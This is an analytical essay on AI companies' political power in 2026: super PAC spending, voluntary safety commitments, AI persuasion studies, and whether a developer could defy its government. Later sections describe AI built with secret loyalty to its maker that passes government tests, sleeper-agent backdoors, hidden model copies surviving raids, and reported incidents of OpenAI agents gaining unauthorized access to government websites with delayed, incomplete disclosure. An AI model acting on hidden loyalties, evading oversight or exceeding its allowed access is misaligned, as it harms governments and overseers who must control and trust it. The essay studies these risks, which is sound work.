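After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it had started with (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics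 was clearly not working.

Backing safe candidates makes a group look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake's reported success rate was about 92%, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Success rates don't measure a donor's influence on safe winners, who may still be grateful for the money and take the donor's calls.

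The losses do not prove that AI money was useless or harmful to the candidates who received it. Graham's opponent used the money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Voters also cannot react against money they do not notice. In a Texas primary, Chris Gober won the nomination after Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for him that never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

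### Attempts to override state laws

Leading the Future's main policy goal had already failed in Congress. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws he considered too burdensome.

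The White House also pressed individual legislators. It urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia refused, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). California and New York have also kept their laws on frontier developers.

Companies had more success weakening a law than stopping one. New York's legislature originally set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the fine to $1 million. However, Hochul also wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, which already had a $1 million limit, so she might have asked for the same change without any lobbying.

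Someone can support a national standard and still favor regulation, since a strict federal law could protect people in states that have no AI law. But Congress might override the state laws and put little or nothing in their place, which would remove most of the binding safety rules that US developers face. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it announced its $20 million donation, opposing a freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU (2026).

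### The "morally binding" commitment

In September 2026 the federal government chose a voluntary agreement over a law. Public concern had grown after a hack of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the hack had led to a class action against OpenAI. Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, to accept independent audits, and to have a board committee review their progress.

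Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. On 3 December the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force set their first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that missed a deadline would be embarrassed but would break no law. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish companies for deceiving customers with false promises, but Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

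In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

The industry did well if judged by results, as Zingales recommends, because it avoided binding federal rules at a time of strong public pressure. But lobbying may not have been the reason, since Trump already opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly proposed laws with compulsory government testing, which the commitment does not require. They may have been relieved that their proposals were not adopted, but their public statements are not enough to establish that. Early drafts of the commitment would be better evidence because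 they would show whether the companies had weakened it.

### Whether AI can change voters' minds

Advanced AI could give a developer new ways to influence politics. One is to persuade voters directly, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of people.

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 adults in Britain took part, and most of them discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message the same model wrote. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points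 on average, and by 26 points among people who disagreed at first.

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in their views. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to each person added little. The models persuaded mainly by presenting a lot of information. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive condition, about 30% of their factual claims were wrong.

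In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. Talking with a model also had large effects on opinions about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Opinions about how to regulate an AI company may be more like opinions about that measure than like loyalty to a presidential candidate, because few people have held them for long.

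None of these experiments measured votes. A 10-point change on a scale does not mean that 10% of people switch sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 still prefers the same candidate. The participants had also agreed to a political conversation and finished it, while most voters would ignore a campaign's chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks LLM Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) took this into account. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At those prices, $100 million would persuade 1.4 to 2.1 million people instead of one million, but the researchers thought that campaigns would find it much harder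 to use chatbots on that scale.

Millions of people already talk to a leading developer's assistant, and the developer could train it to favour the company's position when asked about AI regulation. A strong bias would be risky, because journalists and competitors could ask the same questions and compare the answers. A slight bias would be harder to prove but would probably persuade fewer people. The developer's opponents could also use persuasive AI. In British experiments, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o after special training.

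The experiments are even weaker evidence about officials. A minister deciding whether to break up a company has advisers, hears from its competitors and may lose office over a mistake. The tested models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more persuasive, but a larger effect on survey answers would still not show how ministers decide.

### Cheap legal and policy work

A developer might gain more by using AI to produce legal and policy work, because a regulator can lose if it makes a single mistake. Zingales describes a 2011 case in which the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, sued over a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have helped large investors nominate company directors. An appeals court struck down the rule because the commission had not properly analysed its costs and benefits. The commission could have done the analysis and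 tried again, but when Zingales offered to do it for free, the chairwoman told him that the agency had many other things to do.

AI could make such challenges much cheaper. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. If an agency had ten lawyers and each serious comment took an hour to read and answer, 2,000 comments would take them five weeks and 20,000 would take almost a year. A developer could also use its AI to draft model bills for fifty state legislatures, look for errors in the agency's economic analysis and prepare a lawsuit against every new requirement. The developer might not need to win if its technology were advancing quickly, because a year's delay could make the rule obsolete.

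Companies have tried to overwhelm regulators with comments before. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net-neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them. The commission repealed the rules, as the companies wanted, but its majority had favoured repeal from the start. Officials can also ignore thousands of copies of the same letter, but they could not safely ignore thousands of different, well-researched comments, since a court might later decide that one of them had deserved an answer.

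Regulators can also use AI to sort comments, find repeated arguments and draft replies. This would restore much of the balance if they had models as good as the developer's and enough staff to check the results. They would be at a disadvantage if the developer kept its best model to itself, or if they had to rent their AI from the company they were regulating.

### What has limited the industry's influence

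In 2026 AI companies often worked against each other. Public First existed to oppose Leading the Future, so politicians who wanted stricter rules could expect support as well as attacks. When the companies did agree, as in their request for an antitrust exemption, the Trump administration resisted. But much of this division comes from competition between developers. If one company gained most of the industry's revenue, its rivals would have less money to spend against it, as Zingales's argument implies.

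Public hostility was a stronger limit. In a September CNN poll, over 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes concerned local construction, and people who oppose a nearby data centre may have no opinion on breaking up its owner. Still, the votes gave politicians a reason to be seen opposing the industry, and a dominant company would be an easier target than a group of competitors.

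The US government also acted against AI companies while it was close to the industry. The Trump administration had based much of its economic programme on AI, yet it imposed the export controls of June 2026 on Anthropic. Those controls are weaker evidence of how it would treat a developer the president likes, because Anthropic was already in a public dispute with his administration. Google is a better test because it spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, and it signed the September commitment. The Justice Department still asked a court to break up Google's advertising business, and the refusal came from a judge rather than a politician.

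## Whether a company's AI could defeat or subvert its government

A company that lobbies its government still has to accept what the government decides. With sufficiently powerful AI, the company might be able to defy the decision, or place its own AI inside the agencies that would carry it out. No developer could do either in 2026, so the case for concern depends heavily on forecasts.

### Cotra's argument

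In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues that the leading AI company could gain power over the state that is supposed to control it. She starts by noting that the best companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years, and she considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. Epoch AI's index scores from late 2026 support this.

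Cotra then expects automated research to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which supports the idea that a lead would grow, but not that it would become enormous. At that doubled pace, a model with a three-month lead can handle tasks about twice as long as its rival can. At ten times the earlier pace, the tasks would be 44 times as long. Cotra's argument needs a speed-up closer to tenfold, which nobody has observed. She acknowledges that the outcome depends heavily on how fast the feedback loop runs.

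MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI does about as much thinking as people do, total research effort will grow far faster than it ever has, fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. The computing power used in the largest training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year, and better training algorithms and better use of finished models each add roughly a factor of three. They accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less. Tom Davidson told the European Center for Populism Studies that there was perhaps a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. A shortage of chips or experimental results could prove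 these forecasts wrong.

Cotra's next premise is that people will need AI to defend themselves against AI, as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This is already true in software security, where models such as Mythos find so many flaws that developers need AI to repair them in time. Her other examples are predictions: fraud too fast for human auditors, propaganda that could persuade people of almost anything, and drones that could hunt down anyone in the world. The persuasion experiments of 2025 found much smaller effects than she predicts for propaganda.

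Defenders may not need the best AI. A software company can use a weaker model to analyze its full source code, which an attacker with a stronger model may never see. An agency can also disconnect a vulnerable computer from the internet without using any AI.

The final step of Cotra's argument is that one company's AI gets so far ahead that neither human institutions nor any other AI can defend against it. Law enforcement and the military would then have to rely on that company, and people might need Claude, in her words, "to protect ourselves from Claude". This was not the case in 2026, when the Pentagon could replace Claude with competitors' models in seven months. In her argument, the state would be in danger even if the AI did exactly what the company wanted.

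### AI that is secretly loyal to its maker

A company that the state relies on could sell it AI that serves the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a coup needs many people's cooperation, since even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI that could do all their jobs would remove this obstacle, because one person could command the entire workforce.

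"AI-Enabled Coups" distinguishes singular loyalty from secret loyalty. A robot army with singular loyalty might openly put a president's orders above the law. AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of a small group. A head of government can order the army to adopt openly loyal machines, but a company has to hide the loyalty because no army would knowingly buy weapons that obeyed their manufacturer.

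A chief executive could turn the company's AI against the government in stages. The company would first replace its researchers with AI that obeyed the chief executive. That AI would make the next generation of models loyal to the chief executive without anyone else knowing, and each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor. The government would test the models, find nothing wrong and put them to work. Since thousands of AI workers can be copies of the same model, the company could control all of those workers by compromising only a few models. In the report's most extreme example, military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

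In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared and then do something harmful. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A secret loyalty to the model's maker would be much harder to create than a response to a cue, because the model would have to work out what the company wanted in situations nobody had foreseen, hide its loyalty from every tester, and decide when to act. On a classified network, it might have to do all this without instructions from the company.

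The San Francisco case established that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude that the military has installed. This makes remote control unlikely, but a model could still act on a loyalty it acquired in training. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. This was a good answer to the accusation against Anthropic, but it also means that the Pentagon would have trouble ruling out a secret loyalty in a competitor's model.

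For now, a company's own employees are a strong safeguard, because many people prepare the training data, write the code and test the results, and any of them could report a plot. If AI takes over the research, their numbers and knowledge will matter less, so this protection could disappear just as an AI's secret loyalties become more dangerous.

A developer's AI may favour the developer even without a secret plan. In its note on world government, Forethought points out that whoever builds an AI must decide whose instructions are final when its written principles are unclear. The obvious choice is the company's board or chief executive. Corporate rules might not restrain a chief executive who has such an AI. The chief executive could outwit the board, collude with the board and the largest shareholders, or ignore them all.

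Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to compromise several companies' models or face resistance from those still loyal to the state. Cotra would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to adopt internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. She adds that an outside party would have to check compliance. That party would need access to the training process, because a model with a well-hidden loyalty might answer every test question correctly.

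### Keeping the strongest model in-house

A company could also threaten the state by withholding its best model from the government. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same report, describes a leading project that runs millions of superintelligent systems at once, with access limited to a few executives or officials, or even one person. Those with access could use the systems to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people or attack computers. Cotra thinks such an AI workforce might quickly develop weapons that threaten the US military.

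This plan would be hard to recognize early because restricted access alone is weak evidence of a company's intentions. Executives could defend exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity, and they would often be right. For example, Anthropic limited access to Mythos because attackers could misuse it, and the US government wanted even tighter limits.

Computer attacks would probably be the quickest way for a company to use an exclusive model against its government, because they need no factory. The company might be able to disrupt the networks the government uses to coordinate its police and army. But soldiers can occupy a building without the internet, so the company would still need physical force or obedient officials to take control. Superhuman engineers could design a drone in an afternoon, but producing weapons would take longer, because someone would have to buy the materials,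 build the factories and test the results. Those steps would also give the government more chances to notice.

Cotra proposes making companies sell any model they use internally. This would end the period in which only the developer has its best model, but it would also give criminals earlier access to dangerous abilities and competitors more outputs to copy. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, which could mean starting with government testers and the people who defend important networks.

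Neither rule would make the parties equal. A government that could buy the leading company's model might still be able to run only thousands of copies while the company ran millions on its own chips. To close that gap, the government would need its own compute or a legal right to some of the company's.

Keeping several companies at the same level would also prevent one from gaining exclusive power. But according to Cotra, this is hard to engineer, and a closer race leaves each company less time to make sure its AI is safe.

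### Growing beyond the state's reach

A company might escape its government's control without weapons if it became rich enough. No company is close to that rich. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue of about $65 billion is roughly 0.05% of a world output of some $120 trillion. Its revenue would have to grow 18-fold to reach 1%. That would take 15 months at its recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, but no company of anything like this size has ever kept up such growth.

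Wealth alone would not protect a company from its government. Shares, patents and bank deposits are valuable because courts enforce the owner's claim to them, and a government has more reason to tax a richer company. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. By that definition, a company would have power over its government only if it could withstand the government's opposition. It would need factories, robots and data centres that the state could not seize, or the state would have to be the more dependent of the two.

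*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that requires no plot. They argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not function without human participation. If AI does most of the work, a state can fund itself mainly by taxing AI profits, and its citizens lose much of their ability to influence it. Companies that profit from replacing people also have more money to shape policy and public opinion, which helps them replace still more people, and anyone who resists may lose out to competitors who don't.

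This argument is about people losing influence, and it does not imply that companies would defeat states. A government that depended on one company's taxes might end up serving that company, but it might also become the company's very powerful owner or regulator and no longer have to please its voters. The outcome would depend partly on who controlled the army and the data centres.

### The state's physical advantages

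Today a frontier developer depends on people, buildings and electricity that its home state can reach.

| Advantage | What the state can do | What would have to change for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Arrest executives, enter offices and seize equipment | The AI keeps working without the arrested people, and armed machines or disloyal officials keep the police out |
| Courts | Freeze bank accounts and order suppliers to stop serving the company | The company can make everything it needs, or it acts before a judge can rule |
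| Power supply | Disconnect a data centre from the grid | The site has generators and fuel that the state cannot cut off, or essential services would fail along with it |
| Data centres on its territory | Occupy them or, in an emergency, destroy them | Enough chips are in other countries whose governments protect the company |

A few of these changes have begun on a small scale. Some large data centres generate their own electricity from gas, although a government can close the pipeline. OpenAI has backed a large computing site in the United Arab Emirates, where American police have no authority, but the US government still controls exports of the advanced chips that such sites need.

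MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no single group can gain too much power. This would give other democracies some protection against an American president or company that controlled superintelligence. The US government would also have less direct control over an American developer, because it would need allies' help to shut down the company's foreign sites.

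A copy of a model hidden on a small cluster could survive a raid on every large data centre. The company would still lose most of its strength, because running a workforce of millions of copies takes far more chips than a small cluster holds.

Speed could weaken the state more than secrecy could. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological and political changes happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin took 17 days to issue her injunction. In those 17 days, a company whose research ran at ten times the earlier pace would make almost six months' worth of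 progress.

The June 2026 shutdown took a single day, so governments can sometimes act faster than courts. However, the company obeyed the order. If a company resisted, officials would have to find all its large sites and act against them at about the same time, with little chance to correct mistakes.

All four advantages could fail together if the state handed its own work to the developer's AI. If the same company's models dispatched the police, managed the grid and passed on the army's orders, their secret loyalty to the company could stop a raid without a fight, because the order might never reach the officers. A state can make this less likely by leaving people in charge of a few simple things, such as the switches that cut power to a data centre and the weapons of the units that guard it.

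### OpenAI's agents on government websites

The state can use its physical strength only if someone notices the danger. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had gained unauthorized access that summer to websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agencies said that the incidents exposed no private data, according to Elliott and Huo (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, reports that the agents also targeted a Department of Education website and that all of this happened during testing.

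OpenAI had not noticed the intrusions. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered them, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Transluce soon published more cases. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found that agents had aggressively probed websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. Agents had also tried crudely and unsuccessfully to break into an Education Department site and Canada's national archive. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

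In the cases Transluce describes, the agents appear to have been looking for public data and to have used unacceptable means to get it. None of this suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack the government, but it does show that a leading developer did not know what its own agents were doing. If a company can overlook agents that leave traces on public websites, it might also overlook an employee or an AI hiding a change to the next model.

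Governments may also have to wait for a company to tell them what it knows. In June an OpenAI agent got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August but did not inform the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, the company published a list of incidents that omitted this one.

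The White House commitment of September 2026 would not necessarily alert the government to such problems. Görgen notes that auditors will report to a committee of each company's board, not to any public authority. If an auditor found signs of a secret loyalty, the commitment would not require the directors to tell the government. If the directors were part of the plot, the audit would alert them that it had been detected.

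Transluce's work shows that outsiders can catch misbehaving agents on the open internet. But outsiders have no comparable records of what a model does inside its developer's data centres or on a classified military network, where the most serious misconduct could happen.

### How likely a company takeover is

Forethought published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus, on 26 November 2026. The paper puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points, while most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company.

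The estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both would have to halve the figures, to about 12% for any small group and 4% for a company leader acting without a head of government. They would also have to consider the other outcomes, including AI that nobody controls.

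To reach the figures, nonplus divided the overall risk into separate routes, considered the obstacles to each, and combined direct gut estimates with the results of a simple model. The model's inputs are also gut estimates. Breaking a large question into smaller ones can expose inconsistent beliefs, but it adds no observations, and no company with superintelligence has ever confronted a state. The author therefore gives wide ranges.

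A simplified example shows how much such judgments affect the estimate. Suppose a company had to get far ahead of its competitors, avoid government action until it was ready, and then defeat any attempt to stop it. If each step had a 40% chance of success given the ones before it, the company's overall chance would be about 6%. It would be 12.5% at 50% per step and about 22% at 60%. Few people could confidently choose between 40% and 60%, so the figure of 8% is best read as one informed person's opinion that the danger is real but smaller than the danger from heads of government.

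nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because the company's own government is an obstacle. Officials can notice its growing power and are strong enough to step in. The events of 2026 are better evidence that officials can step in than that they would notice in time. Commerce officials got two leading models withdrawn within a day, but OpenAI did not even know that its agents had entered government websites, and officials still have little independent information about models that developers use only internally. If a company's most important progress took place in private, the government might not realize how powerful it had become until the company was ready to resist.

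The government is also no obstacle if its leader sides with the company. A president could protect the company from regulators and prosecutors, and the company could supply AI that obeys the president instead of the law. nonplus counts such alliances separately from the 8%, so that figure understates how often a company might help overthrow a democracy. A chief executive who expected to lose a fight with the government would have good reason to offer its leader a partnership.

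## Whether legal remedies are enough

Suppose a state has every legal power it could want over a leading developer, including the power to restrict the company's models, break it up or buy it. On one view, the developer's dominance then stays reversible however large the company grows, because the law always allows the state to undo it.

### The case for relying on the law

A legislature can replace laws that no longer work. Congress took ownership of the country's fissile material in 1946, and Senator Sanders has proposed a single bill that would give the public half the stock of every large AI company. A developer also depends on the courts to protect most of what it owns.

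Governments also have stronger powers than they normally use. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, September 2025) concluded that no US agency had general authority to restrict the release of AI models, except perhaps under emergency powers. Nine months later, the Commerce Department took two models off the market with an export rule it had never used that way.

Legal orders also work on people who disagree with them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the June letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company thought the government was mistaken, because the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find them too. It still switched off its best products that day. Officials would have needed much longer to convince the company.

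The state may also have plenty of time to act. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect advanced AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. If a developer needs years to become established in hospitals, banks and ministries, a legislature can respond during that time.

### The case against

The June order is weaker support than it looks, because the government lifted the controls before any court ruled on them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to show clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. A developer with enough money to wait for a court decision could use both rulings to challenge an improvised order. Mark and Scher doubt that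 the Defense Production Act would help the government, since Congress wrote it to secure supplies rather than to keep products off the market.

Congress could pass a clearer law, but it often waits for a disaster. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and that Congress passed its main banking reform well after the 2008 financial crisis. Those delays were harmful, but airlines and banks did not become too powerful to regulate in the meantime. A developer with a self-reinforcing lead might become that powerful before Congress acts.

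Many AI rules also apply late in a model's life. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey of AI governance documents which found that most attention goes to deployment, operation and monitoring. By then, the developer has made design choices that are hard to undo through legal controls. If a developer uses its best model only for its own research, such rules may never apply to that model.

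Legal remedies can keep an AI developer's dominance reversible only if the state can finish using them before the developer is able to resist.

### The timing condition

The requirement can be written as an inequality:

notice + decide + enforce < deadline

"Notice" is the time officials take to learn that a developer is becoming too powerful. "Decide" is the time they take to choose a remedy, and "enforce" is the time until the remedy works. The deadline is the point after which the state can no longer prevail. All the times are measured from the day the developer's lead starts to reinforce itself.

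Nobody knows how long the state has to act, so the example below assumes two years in the slow case and six months in the fast case. Neither figure is a forecast. The example also assumes that officials need three months to notice and one month to decide. Australia waited roughly three months to hear from OpenAI about the agent that had entered its Medicare portal, but a hidden research lead could take longer to discover.

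| Remedy | Time to enforce | Total time | Two-year deadline | Six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order (June 2026) | Hours | 4 months | In time | In time |
| Order that must first survive in court (Pentagon case, from lawsuit to appeal ruling) | 6½ months | 10½ months | In time | Too late |
| Replacing the developer's AI in government (Pentagon, 2026) | 7 months | 11 months | In time | Too late |
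| New regulation under an existing law | 7 to 12 months | 11 to 16 months | In time | Too late |
| Antitrust case (Google) | 3½ to 5 years | About 4 to 5½ years | Too late | Too late |

According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public gets between 30 and 180 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. Drafting the rule and answering the comments would take more time. If Congress first had to create an agency, that could take years.

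In the fast case, only the export order arrives in time, with two months to spare. If officials took five months to notice instead of three, even an order that worked instantly would be too late. A government that expected a short deadline would therefore gain more from better information about developers than from faster courts. If it had two years, it could use most remedies, but an antitrust case would have to take less than half as long as the faster of the two cases against Google.

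A remedy can also arrive in time but restrict the wrong activity, as a ban on sales would if the developer's lead came from internal research. An order that restricted training and internal use could slow the developer while a more lasting remedy took effect. In the fast case, two months remain after officials have noticed the problem and decided to act. If the order cut the developer's progress to a quarter of its earlier pace, those two months would become eight, long enough to replace its AI in government. To allow time for a three-and-a-half-year antitrust case, the order would have to nearly halt progress, cutting it to less than 5% of the earlier pace.

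Congress could save time by passing the necessary powers in advance. It can exempt an agency from White House review or from public comment, and the law already has exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs. Courts sometimes read these exceptions generously. The D.C. Circuit upheld officials' decision to skip the comment period for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' licences for security reasons, even though the rule came more than a year after the September 11 attacks that prompted it.

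Powers that let officials act faster are also easier to misuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision "entirely arbitrary", since it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and the government's existing quarrel with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. According to Mark and Scher, courts expect a licensing system that affects speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A law could include all of these and still let officials act within days.

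### How rivals and the state support each other

Rivals can shorten every stage of the state's response. The warning that led to the June order apparently came from Amazon, according to Transformer. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models, so it had the expertise to recognize a problem. Officials can also decide more easily and act faster when they have good replacements, as the Pentagon did.

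The state can help rivals survive. It can stop the leader from buying them, make the leader share data with them, as the court did in the Google search case, or divide government contracts among several suppliers. It may also have to protect their access to hardware, because the loss of a single supplier could stop every rival at once. Akimitsu finds that the markets behind AI chips are far more concentrated than the market for models. On a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000, advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 and the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips) scores 10,000. Much of this capacity is abroad, beyond the reach of US antitrust law, so the government would have to rely on trade and industrial policy.

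Government oversight can also protect the leader. The June executive order lets developers and officials jointly choose "trusted partners" who get new models early. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long early access may last, and argues that the largest companies could use their influence over officials to entrench themselves. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the test for which models the framework covers is classified, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model qualifies. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

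A small company without lobbyists would find such a system harder to deal with than Google would. But the framework covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. A rival whose model fell below the threshold could release it immediately while the leader waited up to 30 days, so the rule might slightly help followers catch up. The net effect depends on how officials use their discretion.

If rivals disappeared, the state would keep its legal powers but would find them harder to use. It could no longer replace the leader's AI in seven months, because someone would first have to build a comparable model. If the state lost its power instead, the leader could buy its rivals, sign exclusive deals for the chips they needed, or steal their work, and the rivals would have no effective court to turn to.

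Either kind of reversibility can survive without the other in some conditions. A state can control a monopolist, as US states control electricity companies, if it can see what the company does and keep the service running under new management. Rivals can end a developer's dominance without the state's help if they are close behind and can get enough chips. For example, customers in a country with no power over Anthropic could leave it for a Chinese open-weight model. This competition would weaken the leader but give that country's government no control over the companies that replaced it.

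### States without jurisdiction

Most governments are in that position. The June order barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they lived. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the order made no exception for allies. On 14 June the European Commission responded that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Access returned only after the Commerce Department finished its own review and lifted the controls (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

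Foreign governments can therefore lose an American developer's services when the US government uses its own powers, and they cannot break up the developer, take it over, or force it to give them access. Financial regulators abroad wanted their banks to have Mythos, for example, but ORF Middle East points out that no foreign institution could compel a private American company to supply it.

Austria urged the EU to look into hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). European data centres would not have prevented the June cut-off, because the order depended on users' nationality, not where the computers were. Moving the company's headquarters and staff to Europe would give the EU real jurisdiction, but the US government could try to stop the model weights from leaving the country.

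A foreign state can ban a developer or require it to follow local rules to do business there. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that the threat of losing European customers has changed how large US technology companies behave. It recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others also pool their government purchases to guarantee customers for alternative suppliers. But restricting market access only puts pressure on the company. In June, Anthropic wanted to serve Europeans but its government would not let it, so a European fine would have achieved nothing. A ban also hurts the country that imposes it if no other supplier is as good.

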